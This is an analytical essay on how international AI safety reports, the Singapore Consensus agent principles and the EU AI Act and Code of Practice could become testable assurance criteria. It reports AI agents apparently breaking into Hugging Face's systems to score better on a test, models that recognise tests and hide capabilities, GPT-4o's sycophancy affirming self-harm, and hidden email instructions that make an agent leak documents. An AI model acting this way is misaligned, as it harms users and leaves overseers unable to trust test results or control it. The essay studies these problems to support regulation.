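The first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, and two shorter Key Updates followed later that year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for a single yearly report. The second update (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025), published in November, covered safeguards and risk management. It reported that the number of companies with Frontier AI Safety Frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. These frameworks describe the tests and safeguards that developers intend to use as their models become more capable.

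By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had more evidence for some findings and had revised others. Security analyses by AI companies indicated that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI tools in real cyberattacks. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Over the same period, testing before release had become less reliable.

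Safety frameworks and new instruments such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are the best candidates for turning findings into methods. Bengio and colleagues see a trend towards more standardised evaluation and incident reporting, but they still list limited standardisation as a challenge. More companies have adopted safety frameworks without agreeing on a common test, and the frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define capability thresholds, and what happens when a model reaches one.

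The biggest apparent change concerns loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February they wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, apparently to do better on the test. The UN panel responded in September with a further report. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it had now come together in a real system.

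Loss of control seems to have gone from an open question to a finding within seven months, but its definition also changed. Hindustan Times reports that the UN panel defines it as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People eventually stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, so it would probably fall outside the International AI Safety Report's February definition. The panel says that stopping it once is no assurance that humans can reliably control such agents. If a regulator wrote "no loss of control" into a rule without defining it, whether this incident broke the rule could depend on which report's definition was used.

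### Three statements as parts of a criterion

Three statements show how close the reports come to setting a criterion. The UN panel insists that evaluators test the whole deployed system. It also says there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. The International AI Safety Report says that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

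| Part | Test the whole deployed system | No guarantee that agents follow instructions | Extra safeguards where tests cannot rule out help with weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Configuration only | Following instructions | Meaningful help to novices |
| Test procedure | What to include, but not how to test it | None | Tests before release, which each developer chose |
| Limit | None | None | No number, and "meaningful" is open to interpretation |
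| Confidence required | None | None, though "guarantee" suggests certainty | Enough to rule the help out, with no figure |
| Consequence of failing | None | None | Additional safeguards |

The statement about weapons is the most complete, although it describes what companies chose to do and nobody proposed it as a rule. It also deals with uncertainty in a useful way, because the safeguards apply unless tests exclude the danger. Such a rule would cover many harmless models, since it is hard to exclude a danger by testing. A regulator could tolerate more of these false alarms than under a rule that banned release, because extra filters are a nuisance for the developer and some users but a much smaller burden than a ban.

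### Citing a negative finding

Suppose a developer applies for approval and claims its tests have proven the email agent safe. The regulator could reject the claim by citing the evaluation gap and the UN panel's statement that no such guarantee exists. Neither gives a limit, but the regulator doesn't need one to reject a claim of proof, which fails whether the limit is 1% or some other figure. The regulator would not have to commission new research, and the company would find it hard to dismiss the answer as one official's opinion.

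A published finding could also matter in court after an accident. At the launch of the preliminary report, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). He was addressing governments, but a court might apply the same reasoning to a company that claimed nobody could have foreseen an agent's disobedience. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, so the effect of such a finding is uncertain.

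A careful developer, however, would submit a safety case arguing that the agent is acceptably safe, without claiming proof. The regulator cannot rebut that argument by pointing out that safety is not guaranteed. The findings about testing are more useful here, because they bear on the quality of the developer's evidence.

A developer can use even these findings against the regulator. Bengio and colleagues say that benchmarks often overstate what a system can do in practice. If a model does alarmingly well on a test of hacking skills, its developer can cite this evaluation gap to argue that the model would be less dangerous in the real world. The finding on evaluation awareness, by contrast, gives the developer little reason to dispute a failed test. A model that recognises a test and hides a capability looks safer than it is, which gives the regulator a reason to doubt a pass.

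The effect of doubts about the tests also depends on who has the burden of proof. Such doubts count against approval if the law requires developers to show that a product is safe, but they change nothing if the law allows any release unless the regulator can show danger, because a lack of evidence for safety is not evidence of harm.

Finally, a general finding applies equally to every developer. A regulator who rejected all applications because of it would treat a company that had investigated evaluation awareness for a year the same as one that had ignored it. The regulator could avoid this by asking each developer how it had dealt with evaluation awareness. A developer could submit evidence that it had given outside evaluators access to the model's internal activations, but a list of test runs that found no problems would not answer the question.

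The February edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, and testing methods may have improved since. Developers may therefore object that the finding is out of date, but later assessments so far give that objection little support. In its September report, as quoted by Hindustan Times, the UN panel leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

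## What the Singapore Consensus agrees on: research priorities and ten principles for AI agents

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel describe how far testing falls short of what a regulator needs. The Singapore Consensus lists research that could close the gap. Its 2026 edition also includes a Companion Report on AI agents, whose ten principles are the closest any of the three panels has come to assurance criteria.

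### From three research areas to four

The 2025 edition sorted technical safety research into three areas. Risk assessment estimates how severe and how likely a harm is, so that people can decide what to build and release. Development covers methods for building trustworthy systems. Control covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when it misbehaves. Casper and Mindermann call this arrangement defence in depth, meaning that each layer should catch some of what the others miss.

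The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus keeps the same three research areas, and the first contains most of the material relevant to assurance criteria. The report calls for benchmarks that stay informative as models improve, predict behaviour in real use and cover many languages. It also describes auditing as an immature field and identifies open questions about how auditors should choose what to examine, carry out audits and report results.

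The Singapore Consensus also calls for test infrastructure that prevents the evaluator from copying the model's weights and the developer from seeing which tests the evaluator runs. A regulator could then publish the rule for the email agent (a leak in no more than 1% of attacks) but keep the 300 attacks secret, so the developer could not train the agent on them. Researchers know that such infrastructure is possible, but engineers still have to build it, and nobody has settled how much access each kind of test needs.

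Casper and Mindermann say that risk thresholds serve as early warnings or as red lines. A red line is a behaviour or capability that a developer must not allow at all. Their example is a system that can "substantially assist malicious users" in cyberattacks, which "may be considered an unacceptable risk". To use this, an official would have to specify what test result counts as substantial assistance and decide whether the risk is unacceptable.

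The fourth area, new in 2026, is societal resilience. Casper and Mindermann added it because a rise in misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It includes incident reporting, faster repair of software flaws and better ways for institutions to recover from disruption. These are not properties of the email agent, so they cannot go directly into a criterion, but they can affect where to set the limit. If companies learn of a leak within minutes and can cancel the exposed passwords, each leak does less harm, and a regulator might reasonably tolerate more of them.

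A note for policymakers sorts the same priorities into seven policy areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. For each area, it explains what is at stake and identifies the research that experts consider most urgent. The note describes itself as "not a policy document", and it offers officials research to fund rather than rules to apply. It ends with needs that all seven areas share, starting with agreed risk thresholds.

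### Agreeing on a question without agreeing on the answer

People can agree that a question matters and still disagree about the answer. A developer who wants a lenient risk threshold and a campaigner who wants a strict one can both support research on thresholds. By supporting it, they accept that nobody has a satisfactory threshold yet, which makes it harder for a company to argue that its own safety framework already contains one.

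People can also agree on a question that research cannot answer. Under biological security, Casper and Mindermann ask for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without access to an AI system, "paired with practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk". Suppose that 12% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with the model's help and 8% without it. A larger study would estimate the four-point difference more precisely, but it could not show whether that difference is unacceptable, because that is a value judgement.

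Casper and Mindermann acknowledge a similar problem elsewhere, which is that people often disagree about how AI systems should behave. They call this "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" but point out that many institutions accept voting as a way to resolve disagreements. Their report does not cover research on AI policy, so they do not discuss who should vote on a threshold.

Casper and Mindermann ask for "clear, operationalizable red lines" on loss of control. They want these for models that undermine human control and for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development beyond what society can manage. In asking for them, they accept that there should be red lines and that testers should be able to tell when a system has crossed one, but the red lines for both cases still have to be written.

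The Singapore Consensus presents risk thresholds as an area of mutual interest, where even competitors gain by working together, and compares cooperation on safety research in general to the way Boeing and Airbus share safety information. The comparison works better for measuring risk than for setting limits on it. Aircraft makers can pool accident data because each learns from the others' crashes, but aviation authorities decide whether an aircraft is safe enough to carry passengers. Not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research questions.

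### The current state of assurance

The Singapore Consensus also contains findings, and those on assurance are mostly negative. Casper and Mindermann judge that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and they make two other judgements that matter for assurance criteria.

The first concerns the worst case. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that a model can do, because an input that nobody tried may produce something worse. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed GPT-4o's excessive sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear), and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. The rule of three bounds how often the email agent leaks under attacks like those in the test, but not how serious a leak could be. An agent that leaks once in 10,000 attacks might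 still leak the company's entire payroll.

Testers can narrow the gap by making a model easier to misuse than the version on sale. They can undo its training to refuse harmful requests, give it extra tools or slightly alter its weights. If it still cannot help with a weapon, the official has less reason to worry about users who get past its refusals. But Casper and Mindermann conclude that established evaluation methods cannot provide high-confidence assurances about worst-case risks.

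The other judgement concerns quantitative verification, which would put a numerical bound on the likelihood of a behaviour and could give assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. One approach is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. Casper and Mindermann say such methods are not currently common or practical for frontier AI systems. Proofs may be more feasible for the ordinary software around a model, such as the containment that restricts which files the model can access.

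Another proposal is a guard, a separate AI system that takes no actions of its own. It estimates the probability that an agent's next action would break the agent's safety rules, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Some versions might have guaranteed error bounds. Someone would still have to choose the cut-off. If it were one in 1,000, an agent that took 10,000 actions a day, each with a probability just under the cut-off, would break its rules about ten times a day.

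### Ten principles for AI agents

The Companion Report on Agentic Risk Management covers a narrower subject in more detail. It arranges ten principles by the stage at which each matters most.

| Stage | Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | An agent gets only the access its current task needs |
| | Traceable identity | Others can establish which agent acted, for whom and with what authorisation |
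| | Auditability | Authorised people can reconstruct and verify what the agent did |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Release criteria match the agent's autonomy, capabilities and setting |
| | Adversarial resilience | The agent can withstand, detect and recover from attacks |
| | Multi-agent stability | Groups of agents resist failures that arise from their interaction |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | A running agent keeps the properties that testers validated |
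| | Interruptibility | People can pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent, and it cannot prevent them |
| | Legibility | People can understand why the agent acted as it did |
| | Human oversight | People make the decisions at defined points, depending on the risk |

The writers began by listing hazards from academic papers, a Chinese standards committee, guidance by several national cybersecurity agencies, and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's list of top risks. They matched each hazard to a principle that would reduce it. As evidence for each principle, they collected what developers and researchers have published about their own practice and what laws, standards and government guidance require or recommend. Where several sources had independently arrived at the same practice, they treated this as a sign of convergence.

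Convergence on a practice is evidence that it is feasible and that experts think it sensible. It is weaker evidence that the practice prevents harm, because companies can copy each other's ineffective controls as easily as their effective ones. The paper calls its findings exploratory and lists studying where these practices hold up in real use as a priority for future research.

Some of the sources are also less independent than they look. The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which supports six of the ten principles, comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, whose staff also worked on the Singapore Consensus. Several companies whose staff contributed also have their own practices cited as examples. Agreement between Chinese and American developers is still informative, but an official should not count each citation as independent support.

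The paper also describes Singapore's framework as "mandating" assurance after deployment, which can mislead readers about its legal force. According to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the framework is non-binding. An official who copied the word into a decision would be citing a duty that does not exist.

The principles vary widely in maturity. Agreement is strongest at the design stage, where developers can adapt established methods from computer security. There are fewer established practices for testing and deployment, the stage at which an official decides whether to pass a system. Multi-agent stability is among the newest principles, and it is difficult to test because companies may be reluctant to let outsiders see how their agents interact with a competitor's.

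Human oversight is older, but Anthropic and Perplexity both report that users who see many approval requests start to approve them without looking. A rule requiring a person to approve every sensitive action could therefore be easy to satisfy but achieve little. A better test would be to mix some obviously harmful requests in with the ordinary ones and count how many the reviewers reject.

The many open problems include risks from the outside tools that agents rely on, methods for pricing insurance against agents' failures, and agents that improve themselves through experience. Self-improving agents are particularly difficult for any pass-or-fail rule, because an agent that passes may have changed substantially a few months later. The proposed controls are for agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and they do not address an agent that works exactly as its engineers built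 it but effectively pursues the wrong goals.

### Least privilege as a pass-or-fail rule

Applying least privilege to the email agent shows how close the principles come to criteria. If a customer asks the agent to chase an unpaid invoice, it needs to read the invoice and write to the client, but it doesn't need personnel files. After sending the reminder, it no longer needs the invoice either. The right-hand column shows one way to complete the rule, using illustrative numbers.

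| Part | In the Companion Report | A possible rule for the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Access at "the minimum necessary" for the current task, adjusted as the task changes | The developer lists the permissions for each type of task, and the agent cannot exceed them without new authorisation |
| Test procedure | Controls to build, such as access checks and isolated environments, but no test of whether they suffice | Testers withdraw permissions and compare completion rates, then try to get past the remaining restrictions |
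| Limit | No number | A permission stays only if withdrawing it lowers the completion rate by more than two percentage points; attempts to exceed the list succeed no more than 0.1% of the time |
| Confidence required | None | 95% |
| Consequence of failing | None | No release until the developer has removed the excess access and testers have repeated the test |

The word "necessary" is hard to apply. Suppose the agent completes 95% of invoice tasks with access to the customer's address book and 94% without it. The developer could call this access necessary because it helps a little, so the rule has to specify how much help is enough. If the rule required a gain of at least two percentage points, the agent would probably have to lose this access, but testers would need a large sample to be sure. With 300 tasks in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.6 points at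 95% confidence, which is too wide to show whether the gain falls short of two points. Reducing it to one point takes about 4,000 tasks in each condition.

Permissions can also substitute for one another. If the agent can find a client's address in either the address book or old messages, withdrawing access to one changes little, but withdrawing access to both stops it from doing its job. Testers who withdrew each permission separately would wrongly conclude that the agent needs neither. They could avoid this by withdrawing permissions one at a time, starting with the most dangerous, and restoring only those the agent turns out to need.

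Checking that the agent stays within its list is easier, because ordinary software enforces the restrictions. For a fixed configuration, testers can check whether the agent can reach each folder and tool, so they don't need to sample. A locked folder also stays locked whether or not the agent recognises that it is being tested. Testers need statistics only for attempts to trick the system into granting more access. If 3,000 such attempts failed, they would support the 0.1% limit, provided they resembled real attacks.

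Some of the sources behind this principle contain limits that don't need a numerical threshold. China's industry ministry recommends that agents never use administrator privileges, a rule an official could easily check. OpenAI's Codex coding agents have network access turned off by default and can edit only the files in their workspace. Anthropic argues that an agent needs restrictions on both files and network access, since a compromised agent could use unrestricted access to one to get around limits on the other. A regulator could turn such practices into a short list of prohibitions without waiting for a general definition of "necessary".

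An agent could meet all these requirements and still fail the test for leaks. To chase an invoice, it must be able to read a confidential document and send a message. An attacker who hides instructions in an incoming email needs only those two abilities to make the agent leak the document. Least privilege reduces the number of files at risk during any one task, but the official would still have to run the 300 attacks.

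### Interruptibility as a pass-or-fail rule

Interruptibility requires that people can pause, redirect and stop an agent and reverse its actions, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls.

| Part | In the Companion Report | A possible rule for the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Property | People can use all four functions "at any point", and the agent cannot interfere | The same, including for any sub-agents to which it delegates work |
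| Test procedure | Design features, such as controls that run separately from the agent, but no test | Testers give 3,000 stop commands during realistic tasks and also try to make the agent disable the controls; they test the other functions separately |
| Limit | "At any point" implies no failures; deployers decide when to intervene | No more than ten messages after a stop command, with failures in no more than 0.1% of attempts |
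| Confidence required | None | 95% |
| Consequence of failing | None | The deployer suspends the agent until the developer has fixed the fault and testers have repeated the test |

The table sets the limit in messages instead of seconds because agents work at different speeds. If an agent sends two messages a second and takes five seconds to stop, ten messages go out after the command. But someone first has to notice that something is wrong. With r messages a second, d seconds until a person notices and s seconds until the agent stops, the number of unwanted messages is

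r(d + s)

If nobody notices the problem for five minutes, the agent sends 600 messages before anyone presses the stop button, and a faster button would prevent ten more at most. A complete rule would therefore also need to limit the detection time d, which depends on the monitoring that the Companion Report covers under runtime assurance.

"At any point" is hard to test by sampling. Suppose the stop command fails only while the agent is handing work to a sub-agent, which takes a tenth of a second in a 100-second task. Testers who press stop at 300 random moments have only about a one in four chance of hitting the fault. They would be more likely to find it if they aimed some of their attempts at moments when a failure seems likely, but they could not apply the rule of three to those attempts because they would not be a random sample.

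The Singapore Consensus calls for shutdown controls that run outside the agent's reasoning loop, and Singapore's case study of the agent OpenClaw recommends putting them on a separate system that the agent cannot alter. Like least privilege, this design makes testing easier, because testers can examine the controls as ordinary software without relying on the agent to comply with a shutdown command.

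Reversal is the hardest of the four functions. Restoring a deleted file from a backup is simple to test, but nobody can unsend an email that the recipient has read. A rule would need to list the irreversible actions that the agent may take only after a person approves them. Because the safeguard then depends partly on approval, the official has to consider whether the people giving it are still paying attention.

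The Companion Report also leaves some of the missing numbers to deployers, who are to "determine intervention thresholds for their operational context and risk tolerance". This is sensible for companies, because a hospital will want to stop an agent sooner than a firm that uses one to book meeting rooms. But a regulator who adopted this advice unchanged would let each company set the threshold it is assessed against.

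### Child-safety filters

Least privilege and interruptibility are fairly clear as properties, but they lack a test and a limit. Child safety is further along. Casper and Mindermann consider the science comparatively mature, and say the main constraints are standardisation, adoption and the need for safeguards that users cannot easily remove. The problem is also urgent. They cite an Internet Watch Foundation estimate that realistic AI videos depicting child sexual abuse rose by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. UNICEF reports that 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had manipulated their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.

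One remedy is to filter abuse material out of training data, since researchers have found illegal content in common datasets. The limit here is much less controversial than a leak rate, because hardly anyone would argue that some amount of child abuse imagery is acceptable in return for a better model. Casper and Mindermann also regard sharing filters as an area of mutual interest, because filters are easy to share and no developer benefits from having the material.

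A strict filter discards little useful data. Suppose a dataset has one billion images, 1,000 of which show abuse. A filter that catches 99% of them leaves ten. If it also wrongly removes 0.1% of the harmless images, the developer loses about a million pictures but keeps 99.9% of the data. The same error rate would be far more annoying in the email agent, where a customer might notice every wrongly blocked message.

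The test is also straightforward. If the filter catches all of 300 known abuse images, and the images are representative, its miss rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence by the rule of three. Most organisations cannot lawfully hold such a collection, so an authorised body would have to run the test. The remaining work is mostly to agree on a common filter and test set and to require developers to use them. More research would help in marginal cases, such as material in other languages, but a regulator would not have to wait for it.

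Filtering does not solve the whole problem, because many abusive images come from open-weight models, which users can retrain after downloading. Casper and Mindermann report that the best current methods for making a model "unlearn" a dangerous capability resist only a few hundred steps of retraining by an attacker. The effects of filtering training data seem to last longer. In one experiment, a model trained without text on biological hazards was over ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as models that developers had tried to make safe after training. Researchers do not yet know for which capabilities this works, so developers would still have no reliable way to comply with a rule that a downloaded model must remain unable to produce abuse images.

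## Where laws and codes for frontier AI take their criteria from

None of the panels can make its findings binding, so a regulator needs a law or code that adopts them. The law or code can use a consensus assessment in three ways.

- It can cite the assessment as background, to explain why the rules exist. Deleting the citation would not change anybody's duties.
- It can take its list of risks from the assessment. Developers then have to test for those risks, which settles part of the property that a criterion covers.
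- It can take the limit itself from the assessment, for instance by failing any email agent that leaks in more than 0.1% of attacks because a panel recommended that figure.

The European Union has a binding law and a detailed code for frontier models, and the published drafts of the code show where some of its contents came from.

### The AI Act's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the companies that develop these models and put them on the market. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the Act's articles on which models count and what their providers must do.

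Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common approximation for the training compute C of a language model is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it comes to 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over.

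This rule is unusually easy to apply. An official needs only the training records, and two officials with the same records should get the same answer. When a model crosses the threshold, its provider takes on more duties, but the model has not failed. The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same group if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The EU AI Act's figure for training compute cannot have come from the International AI Safety Report. The European Parliament had already approved the Act's text when the interim report came out in May 2024, and the Act was in force by the time the first full edition appeared in January 2025. Bengio and colleagues have since cast doubt on training compute as a measure of risk, so their assessment now differs from the law on this point.

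The extra duties in Article 55 require providers to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure. The article does not specify how far providers must reduce a risk. It requires evaluations to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the panels' findings on the lack of standardisation suggest that such protocols do not exist for many risks.

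### How providers set their own limits under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. Its chairs and vice-chairs, whom the Commission appointed as independent experts, describe it on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site on the Act, as a voluntary tool for complying with the law. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the part that matters for frontier models. A company that signs the chapter commits to the following procedure.

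1. It identifies the systemic risks of its model. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others.
2. It writes a Safety and Security Framework, which divides each risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The Framework also has to explain how the company uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this keeps the risk acceptable.
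3. It evaluates the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
4. It compares the results with the tiers, leaving a safety margin for tests that understate the model's abilities, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that fail.
5. It goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
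6. It sends a Model Report with its results and reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market.

Suppose two companies test similar models on the same 100 hacking tasks, and each model solves 55. Company A's highest tier starts at 70 tasks and Company B's at 60. Both add a margin of ten tasks, so they treat the score as 65. Company A's model is still below the highest tier and can go on sale with its existing safeguards. Company B's model has reached the highest tier, so the company must add more safeguards under its Framework before selling it. Both companies have followed the Code, provided that each can justify its tiers.

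CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, confirms that providers set their own acceptable level of risk. It considers it critical that they do so in advance, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. This is some protection, but a company may update its Framework. If Company A raised its highest tier from 70 to 80 tasks, it would have to give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it, with a changelog of what had changed and why. The AI Office would notice a convenient change, but the Code sets no maximum for the tier. Such a change is realistic, given the revisions some companies have already made.

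This procedure depends heavily on the word "acceptable", which the chapter never defines. The glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria in the Framework that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable. A company therefore has to meet its own standard and give reasons for it, and having to give reasons is the main safeguard against an arbitrary standard.

Set out in the five parts of a criterion, the chapter looks like this:

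| Part | What the Code requires | Who fills in the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Capabilities that could lead to each systemic risk | The Code names four risks; the provider adds others and specifies the capabilities |
| Test procedure | State-of-the-art evaluations that are valid and reproducible | The provider and outside evaluators |
| Limit | Measurable tiers | The provider |
| Confidence required | An "appropriate" safety margin | The provider |
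| Consequence of failing | No release, or restriction, withdrawal or recall, until the risk is acceptable | The Code |

The consequence of failing, which the panels' reports mostly leave blank, is the part that the Code settles most firmly.

### Numbers in the Code

The drafters attached nearly all of their numbers to procedures. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. The provider must send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It has ten days to report a model's involvement in someone's death and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. An official can easily check whether a company has met these deadlines, but a company with a dangerous model could still meet them all.

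Security against theft is the main exception. Providers must protect a model's weights against threats that include outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security. An auditor could check the encryption directly and test the other protections by hiring a team of about that size and budget. The result would not depend on how much risk the company was willing to tolerate. Computer security is an older field than AI evaluation, which presumably made it easier for the drafters to be specific.

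For security, the chapter also names an expert report. Providers must describe how far their measures agree with international standards or other guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report". RAND is a US research organisation, and its report describes graded levels of security and the measures each one needs. A provider can compare its own measures with such a list more easily than with a survey of what researchers know, which may be one reason the drafters named a technical report rather than a consensus assessment.

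Another rule in the chapter comes close to a ready-made limit. A provider gets lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. To qualify, the provider must expect no materially different ways for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must also be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.

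If the reference model solves 55 of the 100 hacking tasks, 55 becomes the pass mark for the lighter duties. An official could apply this part of the rule without choosing a number, because the number comes from a product already on sale. But that product's release shows only that somebody found the risk acceptable at the time. A model can serve as a reference if it was on the market before the chapter came out, the provider knows enough about it, and the provider has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

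The Code also requires outside evaluators to test the model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe or the provider has searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluators must be financially independent of the provider and have adequate access, time and information. They measure what the model can do and may report, for example, that it solves 55 tasks. The provider decides whether 55 is acceptable and only has to explain whether and how the evaluators' work influenced that decision.

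### What the drafts took from the International AI Safety Report

The final chapter does not mention the International AI Safety Report or the Singapore Consensus. It could not have mentioned the UN panel's work, because the General Assembly set up that panel only afterwards.

An earlier version did name the Report. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which was open for comment until 15 January 2025, explains how the drafters selected the systemic risks that every signatory would have to consider. One consideration was "coverage", meaning that major international frameworks and guidance sufficiently recognised the risk. The drafters gave four examples of such documents:

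- the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI
- the interim version of the International AI Safety Report
- an interim report by a UN advisory body on AI
- an OECD paper on the future risks and benefits of AI

This is a clear case of using an assessment as a source for the list of risks. The Report's influence is hard to measure because the other three documents may have supported the same choices. The drafters also considered whether providers could assess each risk and whether anyone had already shown how to assess parts of it, so they could have left out a risk that the Report described at length.

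The second draft's list had five compulsory risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination. In the final chapter, discrimination appears only among the examples that providers draw on when they look for further risks. Samwald and colleagues explain that the final list takes "international approaches" into account, but they do not specify which ones. The phrase comes from Article 56 of the Act, and in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) the same group of chairs and vice-chairs had said that it includes standards or metrics from AI safety institutes and standard-setting organisations.

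Providers must define measurable tiers for the four risks on the compulsory list. For other risks, they may use a different kind of acceptance criterion if tiers are unsuitable. An assessment that helps put a risk on the list therefore helps create a requirement to define tiers for it, although providers still choose the thresholds.

The Code treats loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is closer to the UN panel's definition of September 2026 than to the one in the February edition of the International AI Safety Report. Under the Code, a provider would have to consider agents that people can eventually stop, but not reliably.

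The second draft also came closer than the final chapter to taking the limit from an outside source. Its tiers were to be on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible, and at least one tier per risk had to mark an unacceptable level. Providers were to follow best practice, international approaches and any guidance from the AI Office when choosing that level. If an international panel had recommended a limit on hacking ability, the AI Office could have cited this provision as a reason to hold every signatory to it. The final chapter has no such requirement, so Companies A and B can set different limits.

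| Text | Background | List of risks | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 | No assessment named | No assessment named | 10²⁵ operations for extra duties; none for release |
| Second draft of the Code | International approaches and research on AI governance, in general terms | The interim Report and three other documents | No value, but tiers should follow international approaches |
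| Final Safety and Security chapter | No consensus assessment named | "International approaches", with none specified | Each provider's own tiers |

The drafts also contained key performance indicators meant to show whether a company was keeping its commitments. One was the percentage of identified risks for which the company had defined an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100%. Another was the average number of kinds of evidence, other than tests of the model itself, that a Model Report used for the highest tier, with a target of two. These indicators had numerical targets but measured documentation, and a company could reach 100% on the first by setting a very lenient tier for every risk. The third draft dropped the indicators and said not to expect them in the final version.

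### People who worked on both documents

At least three people worked on both the Code and the Report. Bengio chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair of that group, was the lead writer of the Report's 2025 edition. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright, was one of that edition's writers.

Some of the drafters were therefore citing their own work when the second draft cited the interim Report. As with the panels, this makes agreement between the two documents weaker evidence than it looks. It is not a sign of impropriety, since the drafters also named three other documents, and hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society contributed to the drafts.

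The overlap also means that the Report could have influenced the final Code without a citation. For example, both documents deal with models that recognise tests and underperform in them, but the text does not show whether the drafters learned of this from the Report, the research behind it or the companies. The Code sets no limit on acceptable risk, so nobody can trace such a limit back to the Report.

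### "State of the art" and "best practice"

A code can use a general phrase that allows criteria to be drawn from an assessment it doesn't name. The Code repeatedly specifies measures that are "appropriate" or at least "state of the art", and its glossary defines these terms.

Samwald and colleagues define best practice as what providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time. Best practice is therefore a consensus among companies. If every major developer tested its agents with ten rewordings each of 30 attacks, that could count as best practice even though rewordings of the same attack are not independent trials. A panel of scientists could criticise the method, but it would remain best practice until the providers changed their minds.

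"State of the art" means the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. A consensus assessment can help a regulator apply this standard, but a report that more than 100 experts support will tend to describe what most of them already accept. The forefront may be a technique that one laboratory published last month. The Report is therefore better evidence of a minimum than of the forefront. If it describes evaluation awareness as a known problem, a provider that ignores the problem can hardly claim to meet the state of the art.

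The second draft defined state-of-the-art evaluations as those that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators of what a model can do. This would have given consensus assessments a much more direct role, because a regulator could have pointed to a panel's conclusion or commissioned a survey to settle a dispute over a test. But a better test would not have counted until most researchers had heard of it and accepted it. The final wording avoids this delay but leaves the regulator and the company to argue over where the forefront is.

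The final chapter has several other openings for a panel's findings:

- When a provider compiles its list of risks, it must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the EU's scientific panel and other initiatives that the AI Office endorses for this purpose. The AI Office could presumably endorse the International AI Safety Report.
- The safety margin has to allow for tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
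- A provider must update its Model Report when new developments seriously undermine the tests it relied on.

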